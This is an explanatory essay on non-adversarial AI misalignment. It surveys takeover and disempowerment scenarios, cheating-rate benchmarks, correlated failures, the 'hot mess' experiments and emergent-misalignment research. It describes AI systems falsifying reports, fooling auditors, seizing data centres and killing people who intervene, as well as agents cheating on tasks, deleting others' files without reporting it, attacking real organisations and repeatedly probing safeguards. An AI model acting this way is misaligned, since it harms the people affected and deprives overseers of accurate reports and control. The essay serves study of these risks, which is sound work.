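### Christiano's second story

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) extends this process to the whole economy. "Outer" means that the fault lies in the objective people chose, which the systems pursue faithfully.

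AI systems design factories, choose investments and help plan defence. Soon people can't evaluate a factory design or an argument for an investment, so they judge by results. The early failures are crude. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy capture a city because they can hide the loss by corrupting communications. People fix these failures by penalising fraud discovered later, auditing the auditors and adding satellites and cameras.

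The repairs keep working for a long time. When drones become able to steal and kidnap without being traced, new regulations make the attacks traceable. Nobody really understands these regulations, but people can see that they themselves are safe, and they are healthier and happier in every way they can measure.

Meanwhile, people lose the ability to check things for themselves. To find out whether a factory makes ordinary goods or weapons, for example, they have to ask another AI system. Some AI auditors always report no problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in terms people understand. For part of this period, people could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would give up its military standing.

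Near the end, the systems disable or take over the sensors, seize the data centres, replace the incoming data with perfect news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Their objective is still to keep bad reports from appearing, and controlling the reports is now the most reliable way to do that. The story therefore starts with non-adversarial misalignment and ends in a takeover, even though no system hid a different goal at the start.

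In this story, Christiano makes alignment harder and society more competent than he thinks they are. He guesses that the world would take between three and thirty years to go from slightly strange to unrecognisable. In the story, this takes about three years, and he finds it much less frightening if people have longer to solve the problem. He also thinks society might fall apart much earlier, with AI systems openly committing fraud and people unable to agree on a response.

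The least convincing step in the scenario is that every warning fails. An AI auditor that discovered a hidden weapons plant could lead inspectors to a weapon, and evidence is often easier to check than to find. Christiano answers that the dangerous plans would involve machines or interactions that people couldn't understand even if the risks were pointed out to them. This is possible, but only if no important part of the plan is recognisable. However, AI reviewers already miss quite simple things. For example, the monitor accepted Mythos 5's claims about a simulated internet even though it could see the model's actions.

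### Competition between automated firms

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, focuses on the competition around AI systems rather than on individual systems. In its main story, companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies, in mining, construction and manufacturing, begin to trade mainly with one another until they form a self-sufficient "production web".

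The firms also sell people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to stop them. American antitrust law focuses heavily on whether consumers are worse off, and consumers appear to be doing well. Company boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely keeping them content. Once the firms no longer need to keep anyone content, less of what they do benefits people, and they eventually use up or destroy resources such as farmland and drinking water. They don't have to attack anyone, although by then their facilities are too well defended for people to shut down.

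Critch tells the story several times with different details, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers or banks automating instead of being bypassed, but the ending stays the same. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and that friend catches up, so changing one person's mind may be harder than changing the whole group's plan. Similarly, making one company's AI safer might achieve little while the pressure to produce remains.

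Christiano objected to Critch that an automated chief executive aligned with its firm's shareholders should warn them about what is coming and keep paying them. Critch replied that boards would give up their regular reviews with the AI because these slow the company down. Every board might wish the others would stop cutting reviews, but the first company to stop would fall behind its competitors.

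Their disagreement depends partly on how much human oversight slows a firm's growth. Suppose firms making up half the economy keep human reviews and grow by 8% a year, while the rest drop them and grow by 12%. After 30 years, the firms with reviews are ten times as large as they were, but their share of the economy has fallen from 50% to 25%. If reviews slow their growth by only a tenth of a percentage point a year, they still have 49%. Christiano believes preserving human values is a very small competitive disadvantage, even over extremely long periods. Critch thinks ignoring those values could bring a substantial advantage early on, when firms are competing to grow. Nobody has measured how much human oversight slows the growth of highly automated companies.

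The production web is also an imperfect example of AI systems that do what their owners ask. Critch writes that the firms' true objectives are opaque products of training and only loosely amount to maximising production. At least some of the harm therefore comes from ordinary misalignment inside each firm.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more generally that people could lose influence even if each AI system follows its instructions. Under DeepMind's classification, this would be a structural risk.

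People influence an economy or a government partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and boycotts, and partly because it depends on them. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies have to employ people and sell them things. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence is much of the reason institutions have stayed tolerable, and that AI could remove it. They compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less attentive to their citizens.

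The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. Companies that grew rich from AI could also use their money to influence the government and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps more so than today, but have little say over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy. Neither outcome requires AI systems to turn on people, but in the worst versions an automated state treats its citizens as a threat and uses AI-run security forces to prevent protest.

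### Many smaller failures at once

In the scenarios so far, life seems to be going well for most of the story. Barak's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes a "hot mess" in which everyone can see the trouble, and people's reactions make it worse. He gives one possible sequence:

1. Many people lose their jobs and blame AI, rightly or wrongly. Public opposition slows the construction of data centres.
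2. Computing power runs short. AI companies reserve it for their most profitable customers, which increases inequality.
3. Terrorists use AI in an attack that does significant but not catastrophic damage. The American government panics and restricts all new models.
4. The most advanced systems are now available only to AI laboratories and national security agencies. Rumours spread about what they can do, helped by one or two cases in which a misaligned model acted in the outside world without authority.
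5. China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes that it has a large but temporary advantage, and strikes first.

Misalignment plays a minor part in this scenario. People make the fatal decision, and no AI system has to turn against anyone. Barak compares this to the First World War, which none of the participants intended to become a four-year global conflict. He guesses that if advanced AI turns out very badly, it will be through some combination of this kind, but he thinks things are more likely to go well.

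### Would people notice and resist?

People have noticed many of the failures so far. ChatGPT's users complained about its flattery within days. Failures that leave a good-looking result are harder to spot, and two organisations that Claude broke into did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for treating society as passive. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. New technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who struck partly over AI in 2023. AI also threatens highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union regulates AI more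 strictly than the United States does.

This is a good objection to any story in which people quietly become irrelevant, but it is weaker evidence that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. In his 2019 essay, Christiano also allows for popular movements and for countries that sharply restrict AI, but he expects the movements to be badly aimed and the countries to fall behind. Although more conflict makes a quiet decline less likely, it could make Barak's scenario more likely.

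The change may become hard to reverse, and noticing the problem after that would achieve little. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared AI systems to 100 billion employees who do most of the world's work and don't want anyone to undo the arrangement.

Employment figures might not give an early warning. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines disempowerment in real chatbot conversations, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If those teams win on efficiency but their work reflects human values less well, important decisions could start to drift from those values while people still hold the jobs.

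### Would law and competition correct it?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's fear conflicts with what economists know about agents, people hired to act for someone else. Agents who know more than their employers can take advantage of them, but the employers' losses are usually modest. Economists typically model agents as perfectly rational, and their models don't show that smarter agents are more dangerous. Hanson suggests that a twelve-year-old king would probably do better with more capable ministers.

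Carlier and Davidson reply in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) that principal-agent research mostly covers different situations. They searched extensively and found only two papers in which the employer reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that someone can enforce the contract. The young king is safer if rival ministers or a court can expose a dishonest minister, but much less safe if the ministers also run the court.

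They also asked Christiano whether his scenario required AI systems to take unusually large amounts from the people they serve. He said no, because AI systems could take ordinary amounts and make people richer in absolute terms while people's share of influence over the future gradually shrank. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on how much one values influence as well as comfort, unless the AI systems later use their wealth in a conflict with people. Carlier and Davidson add that competition could limit what AI systems take, since an owner could choose among many similar systems. Competition would help the factory owner find a cheaper manager, but it wouldn't help if every manager had learned to satisfy the same auditors.

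Governments have strong tools if they act in time. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests that voters could ban AI from critical sectors, limit the size of AI-run corporations based on their record, or require developers to vary how they train systems so that they don't all share the same goals. Varied training would also make it less likely that a factory and its auditors fail together.

Such laws need someone to enforce them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that once people have lost their bargaining power, the enforcer must be either another AI system or a constraint built into the AI itself. In both cases people are relying on alignment again. Laws could still help, because aligning a system to enforce a rule may be much easier than aligning one to run an economy. But a legislature would be in a much weaker position if it waited until its own officials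 couldn't understand the industries they regulated.

### Institutions already live with bad measures

Schools teach to the test and companies chase quarterly earnings, yet societies where both happen have become richer and healthier. Christiano accepts that the early stages of his story would look much like corporate lobbying. He also thinks people could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes were worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

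The usual reply is that the harm from bad measures has had limits. A factory that fakes its accounts still employs people who know what it makes, and a government that neglects its people will eventually run short of workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues concede that institutions have done terrible things despite these limits, but they argue that the limits eventually caused the worst institutions to collapse, and that an automated economy might not have such limits.

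History can't settle this, because no society has run without most of its people's labour. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking signs such as AI's share of national income, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These would show how much control people had handed over, but not whether the systems still served people's interests.

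Regulators could check more directly by picking a few factories at random each year and having people audit them without AI. If the results kept matching the AI auditors' reports, people would have good reason to trust those reports. If they began to differ, or if the human auditors could no longer finish the job, regulators would have a warning that didn't depend on the AI systems they were checking.

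## What the cases share: how ordinary failures become severe harm

None of the seven cases begins with a hidden goal. The damage each one did, or could do, depends heavily on what the system controlled and how soon people noticed the failure.

| Case | Failure | Authority held | Speed | Can people undo it? | Who or what it affects | Did feedback arrive in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook in Myanmar | Ranked posts by engagement, which probably favoured hateful ones | Chose what users saw first | Instant for each post, years overall | Posts yes, deaths no | Nearly everyone online in the country | No |
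| GPT-4o | Flattered users and reinforced delusions | None beyond giving advice | Minutes to months | The update yes, suicides no | About 500 million weekly users | Within days for the April update, much later for milder sycophancy |
| Coding agents | Deleted live data | Commands on live systems | Seconds | Usually, from backups | One company and its customers at a time | Only after the deletion |
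| Claude's security tests | Attacked real organisations | Internet access that Anthropic thought was off | Hours | Mostly, but not leaked data | A few organisations | Anthropic found one incident seven months late |
| Simulated wars | Escalated and almost never gave way | None yet; a real adviser would shape a leader's options | Perhaps minutes in a crisis | Not after a nuclear strike | Nobody yet, potentially whole countries | Unknown |
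| AI research | Overstated results and hid gaps | Supplies evidence for training and release decisions | Days per project, with effects over later models | Probably, until a model can resist correction | Potentially every user of later models | Reviewers caught it in tests; unclear for real safety work |
| Economy run on proxies (scenario) | Raised the measures instead of what they stood for | Factories, investment and defence | Years | Less and less | Everyone | No, because the reports were false |

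The first three cases involve losses or deaths, although the causal link is disputed for Facebook and ChatGPT. The security tests harmed real organisations, but not severely. No wargame or AI-written safety paper is known to have led to a disaster, and the automated economy is fictional, so the seven cases in the table are not all evidence of the same danger.

How much an AI system could do was a poor guide to how much harm followed. People died after long conversations with ChatGPT, which could only talk. The PocketOS agent could destroy a company's records with one command, but the result was a weekend of disruption for some car rental companies.

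Feedback came fastest when the failure broke something people were using. The rental companies learned of the deletion when customers arrived to collect their cars. Feedback came late when the results still looked good by the usual measures. Engagement was high at Facebook, and Greenblatt's research agents produced reports that looked finished.

### How rare errors add up

A simple formula gives the expected number of severe failures:

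Severe failures = actions × failure rate × share severe if unchecked × share not caught

Suppose AI agents take ten million actions a day and one in 100,000 is harmful. That is 100 harmful actions a day. If 1% of those would do severe harm unless stopped, that is one a day. If people or software stop half of these in time, about 180 a year still do severe harm.

These numbers are invented. If the failure rate and the share of failures that are severe could each be ten times higher or lower, the result could be anywhere from about 2 to 18,000 a year. The formula is more useful for estimating the effect of a change. A company that cuts its agents' failure rate to a fifth but gives them twenty times as much work should expect four times as many severe failures. Moving an agent from car rental bookings to hospital prescriptions raises the share of failures that are severe, even if the agent makes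 the same mistakes as before.

The last term has to be the share of severe failures that reviewers miss, which may differ from the share of all failures they miss. If reviewers catch half of all failures but only a tenth of the severe ones, using the miss rate for severe failures raises the yearly total from about 180 to about 330.

The best public figures on how often current agents misbehave come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 also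 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

Even the lowest of these rates is 800 times the one in 100,000 assumed above, but the two aren't comparable because cheating rarely causes severe harm. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The deletion would annoy the other team but wouldn't kill anyone.

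Gray Swan also counts whole runs, each of which may contain many actions, and presumably chose scenarios that give an agent some opportunity to cheat. Such opportunities may be much rarer in ordinary work. If 1 in 1,000 real actions offered an opportunity to cheat, an agent with Astra's rate would cheat in about 0.8 of every 100,000 actions, and an agent with Grok's rate in about 51. The choice of model could therefore matter a great deal, even if both numbers are far below the reported rates.

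Cheating was common in other tests too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its hacking tests, models tried to cheat in between 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4), according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026).

There is much less evidence about the share of failures that are severe. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts, and a language model rated 3.4% of them severe. That figure is a rough guide at best, because nobody has verified the reports, people are more likely to post about a bad incident than a trivial one, and "severe" means irreversible or critical harm, which could include one person's lost files.

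### When many copies fail together

The formula gives an average, which can hide how bad the worst day might be. Suppose a thousand hospitals each use an AI system to manage their drug supplies, and each system has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The average is ten failures a day, whether or not the failures are related.

If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals will fail on most days, and the others can lend them drugs or take their patients. The chance that even thirty fail on the same day is less than one in a million. But if all the failures come from one shared fault that appears on 1% of days, nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day all thousand hospitals fail at once and none can help the others.

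Real systems fall in between. If nine-tenths of the risk is independent and one-tenth comes from a shared fault, all the hospitals will fail together about once in a thousand days, or roughly every three years. An inspector who watched for a year would probably see only scattered failures and might conclude that the system was safe enough.

Ordinary software can also cause correlated failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. OpenAI's GPT-4o update had a similar reach, giving ChatGPT's users a more flattering model in two days.

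Using models from different companies may reduce shared errors less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Possible reasons include overlapping training data and similar post-training and network designs.

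However, forecasters can make correlated errors without sharing a fault. If two people each give every toss of a coin a 50% chance of heads, both forecasts will be too low when it lands heads and too high when it lands tails, so their errors will correlate perfectly. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that models may agree simply because some questions are hard, so any claim that they agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. The forecasting result is therefore weaker evidence of shared flaws than the high correlations suggest.

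*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that when decision-makers trained their systems on the same data, the errors reliably fell more often on the same people. Results were mixed when they adapted the same base model, because the method of adaptation made a large difference. Two hospitals that use the same base model might therefore not share all of its faults.

Sharing a system can also do harm when the system is working normally. If one employer's software underrates an excellent applicant, a second employer may still hire her if it judges independently, but not if it uses the same software. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a group can make worse decisions overall when all its members use the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate for each member alone.

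Raghavan has since co-written a more sceptical paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which warns against relying on a quick analogy with farming, where planting one species risks losing the whole crop. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that sharing an algorithm makes it more likely that some people will be shut out everywhere. They discuss decisions such as hiring and lending, where the total harm is roughly the sum of the harms from each error. The farming analogy fits hospitals or power stations better, because a thousand simultaneous failures there do far more than a thousand times the damage of one.

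Agents can also pick up faults from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, although they rarely cheated when working alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On new problems, with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on cheating, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

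Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who tests one agent at a time would underestimate both the failure rate and how strongly failures cluster.

### The "hot mess" experiments

Copies of a model fail together more often if they tend to make the same mistake. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (the title is unrelated to Barak's scenario of the same name), Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency by asking a model the same question many times. They split the model's error into bias, the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance, how widely its answers scatter around that average.

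Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers are right on average but scattered.

For example, suppose three models recommend a dose of a drug, and the right dose is 100 mg.

| Model | Doses it recommends | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
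| A | 110 mg every time | 110 mg | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 90 mg half the time, 110 mg the other half | 100 mg | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| C | 98 mg half the time, 114 mg the other half | 106 mg | 36 | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |

A benchmark that reported only total error would rank the three models equally, but model A would overdose every patient.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about the model's own attitudes, such as how it felt about being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works on probabilities.

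Their most robust result is that, in every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. To check, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were much more incoherent.

Model size had a less consistent effect. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, an algorithm that searches for the minimum of a function. Larger networks did better, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so a larger share of their remaining error was incoherent.

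Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a model steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. They imagine a model that intends to run a nuclear power plant but causes a meltdown because it gets distracted reading French poetry.

### Criticism of the experiments

The most detailed criticism comes from the blogger RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He objects that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A superhuman model that almost never failed would score close to 1 if its few tiny errors were scattered, and it could still be very good at pursuing a goal. He also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones.

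The researchers conceded part of this. One of them replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and they revised their summary. Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, defended the main argument. He wrote that if a model's errors are mostly variance, any wrong goal it pursues is unlikely to be the same across copies or over time, which is a much better situation. He also pointed out that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome people didn't want.

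*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* proposes a different explanation for the result on length. A short argument may make only one or two of the possible answers look plausible, while a long one could support any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, whatever model was answering. This is a fair objection to conclusions about how models work, but it matters less when deciding whether to give a model long tasks, because the errors would still be scattered.

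*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that a model can fail by losing track of something it read earlier, by not looking for information it needed, or by knowing the facts and choosing badly. Its author expects the first to explain most of the incoherence on long tasks and suggests testing this by repeating the relevant information just before the decision. Anthropic's reruns of Mythos 5 fit that prediction, since an instruction to stay within the task worked best when it came immediately before the model's next move. The PocketOS agent failed in the second way when it didn't check whether the volume held live data.

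The main limitation of these experiments for non-adversarial misalignment is that they left out badly chosen rewards. The tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't think faulty training objectives contributed meaningfully to the errors. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting errors would come to dominate as more capable models made fewer errors of other kinds. Engagement ranking, sycophancy and the habit of hiding unfinished work all plausibly come from faulty rewards. So although the experiments are some evidence against a stable hidden goal in the 2025 models tested, they provide little evidence on whether the kind of misalignment in these cases will be consistent.

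Whether an error counts as consistent also depends on what is measured. If an agent deletes a different file in each of three runs, its errors are inconsistent when we record which file it deleted, but consistent when we record only whether it deleted one. The models in Payne's nuclear games likewise made varied choices but never made a concession.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors across many copies

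Suppose a manufacturer recalls a contaminated drug, and a thousand hospitals ask the same model what to do. If the model always gets this question wrong, all thousand receive bad advice on the same day. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of getting it wrong, about ten hospitals receive bad advice, and neighbouring hospitals may notice that their own advice is different. Inconsistent errors are therefore like industrial accidents, where one plant catches fire while similar plants run normally.

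A single event can still trigger many failures at once when a model fails only some of the time. If each copy has a 20% chance of mishandling the recall, about 200 hospitals will mishandle it at the same time, even though the same model would usually answer correctly if asked again.

Consistent errors are easier to find if testers think of the right question, because a single attempt reveals them. They are therefore most dangerous in situations nobody tested. Rare, inconsistent errors can survive even thorough testing, but they usually do damage in one place at a time.

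The two kinds also need different remedies. Averaging 25 independent answers from model B would cut its variance from 100 to 4, but model A would still recommend 110 mg. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging reduces variance without affecting bias, but noted that it is impractical for actions in the world, which people often can't reverse. Averaging can't restore a database that an agent has deleted, but a company could ask for several plans and compare them before letting the agent act.

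### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. Only its average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. Developers can therefore correct bad behaviour as it appears, and the mistakes made in the meantime do little harm. In a high-stakes situation, a single decision could be catastrophic, so retraining afterwards would be too late.

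The relief valve agent is in a high-stakes situation because one false report could cause an explosion. Facebook's ranking wasn't low-stakes in Christiano's sense either, even though hardly any single choice about which post to show first mattered. His definition also depends on how quickly people correct the system, and Facebook ranked posts by engagement for years while its moderators missed much of the hate speech in Myanmar. Over that time, billions of trivial decisions could add up to severe harm.

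Low stakes also don't help if the reward is wrong. They give people time to fix a problem, but people still have to find it. OpenAI could retrain GPT-4o as often as it liked, but more training on thumbs-up ratings would have made the flattery worse. In the proxy economy, people keep correcting the systems for years, and each correction teaches the systems to satisfy another faulty measure.

### What accident research adds

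The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, in that their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, because the light tracked the command sent to the valve instead of its actual position. The operators misjudged how much water was in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling.

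The PocketOS deletion fits this account well because it resulted from a token with excessive permissions, a misidentified volume and an interface that imposed no delay on deletions, each of which might have been harmless alone. The immediate deletion is an example of tight coupling, but Railway eventually recovered the data from separate backups.

Perrow also warned that safety measures can cause accidents by making a system more complicated. The American bank outages of November 2026 partly fit this pattern, since staff were rushing to repair security flaws that AI tools had found.

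His pessimism is disputed. Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for long periods with very few serious accidents. These organisations train constantly, keep backup systems and make a habit of reporting small errors. Companies that use AI agents could copy these practices, but developers replace their models about every few months, whereas the crew of an aircraft carrier doesn't have to learn a new kind of aircraft that often.

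Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). In her account, a system is safe if something enforces the limits on what it may do, and a system can fail even when every part works as specified. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most likely because the software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The jolt was normal and the software did what its specification required, but nobody had made sure the software would ignore it.

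Leveson's approach makes Amazon's dispute over whether Kiro's outage was "user error" or "AI error" less important. She would ask why nothing enforced the rule that no one deletes a live environment without a second person's approval. She also stresses that the person or program controlling a system acts on a picture of its current state, and that accidents often follow when that picture is wrong. This applies to the PocketOS agent, which was wrong about the volume, and to the people in Christiano's proxy economy, who are wrong about nearly everything.

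Both theories mostly concern parts that fail passively, such as a valve that sticks. An agent trained to finish its task may instead try one route after another, such as looking for a token that gives it access, so a safeguard that stops nearly all accidental errors may still fail against it. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, an agent that made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

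### When a deployment is critical

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, offer a practical way to judge a deployment before anything goes wrong. They concentrate on conditions outside the model, because researchers don't yet understand well how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. They ask about three things:

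- The deployment context is what people use the system for and the environment it works in. High-stakes contexts include critical infrastructure, the military and AI research.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities that the system has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection.
- Permissions are what people have authorised the system to do with those affordances.

They also recommend checking whether a failure could spread to connected systems.

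A change in context, affordances or permissions can make a deployment critical. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft prescriptions, and a pharmacist checks each one properly. The context is high-stakes, but the model can't give anyone a drug. If the hospital connects the model to the dispensing machines, it gains an affordance. If the hospital then drops the pharmacist's check to save time, the model also gains a permission. One wrong dose could then kill a patient before anyone noticed, even though the model hasn't changed.

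The assessment has to cover what the system can actually do. Crane didn't know that his token could delete volumes, and Anthropic believed that its test environments had no internet access. Assessments based on these beliefs would have described much safer deployments than the real ones.

A system's influence can also exceed its formal permissions. A model that advises a president has no permission to launch weapons, but if it gives the president a bad list of options, the result could still be war.

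The framework is less helpful for systems whose danger comes from their number of users. An assessor who looked at a single ChatGPT conversation would find few affordances and probably not call it critical, even though a flaw repeated across hundreds of millions of conversations might cause severe harm. Similarly, each of the thousand hospitals could assess its own system carefully and find that it could cope with a day's failure by borrowing drugs from its neighbours, without knowing that the neighbours depended on the same model. Only someone with a list of all thousand deployments, such as the developer or a regulator, could see the shared risk.

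Stix and colleagues argue that even solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger, because systems with enough access could still cause a loss of control by malfunctioning. In the harm formula, better alignment lowers the failure rate, but context, affordances and permissions largely determine how many of the remaining failures are severe.

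## Whether such failures stay non-adversarial

Non-adversarial misalignment could become adversarial in several ways. Training on one kind of bad behaviour could make a model hostile in general, an effect researchers have produced in the laboratory. A model that wants high scores could turn against the people who might lower them, and an agent that picks up a harmful goal could pass it on to other agents. Parts of both occurred in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

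### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that each contained a security flaw the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

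Betley and colleagues also trained two comparison models. One learned from secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for the flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Both models behaved normally on ordinary questions, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. The effect seems to depend on what the answer implies about whoever wrote it, since only a malicious programmer would slip flaws into a stranger's software.

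In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same result by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced this result, and some of the resulting models described themselves in their reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona.

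Wang and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity before and after training. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, from its original training text, and that training on bad advice brings out a character who would give such advice.

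Two later studies fit this explanation. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) blocked a small set of persona-related patterns throughout fine-tuning, and the share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random patterns had no effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the patterns to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. A model may need training on examples of an assistant behaving like a villain, as well as on text about villains, to become broadly misaligned.

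These experiments mostly used deliberately bad answers. Ordinary cheating is more relevant to non-adversarial misalignment, and the evidence is mixed on whether it has the same effect. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored 0% on their test of broad misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did find emergent misalignment when they studied reward hacking in the company's production training.

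### Fixes that can hide the problem

Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on just 120 examples of secure code, which cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on good health advice instead worked nearly as well.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had success with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a bad behaviour is acceptable, such as reward hacking on a coding task. A model that cheats after being told this is acting within its instructions, so training is less likely to teach it that it is the kind of assistant that cheats. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's training.

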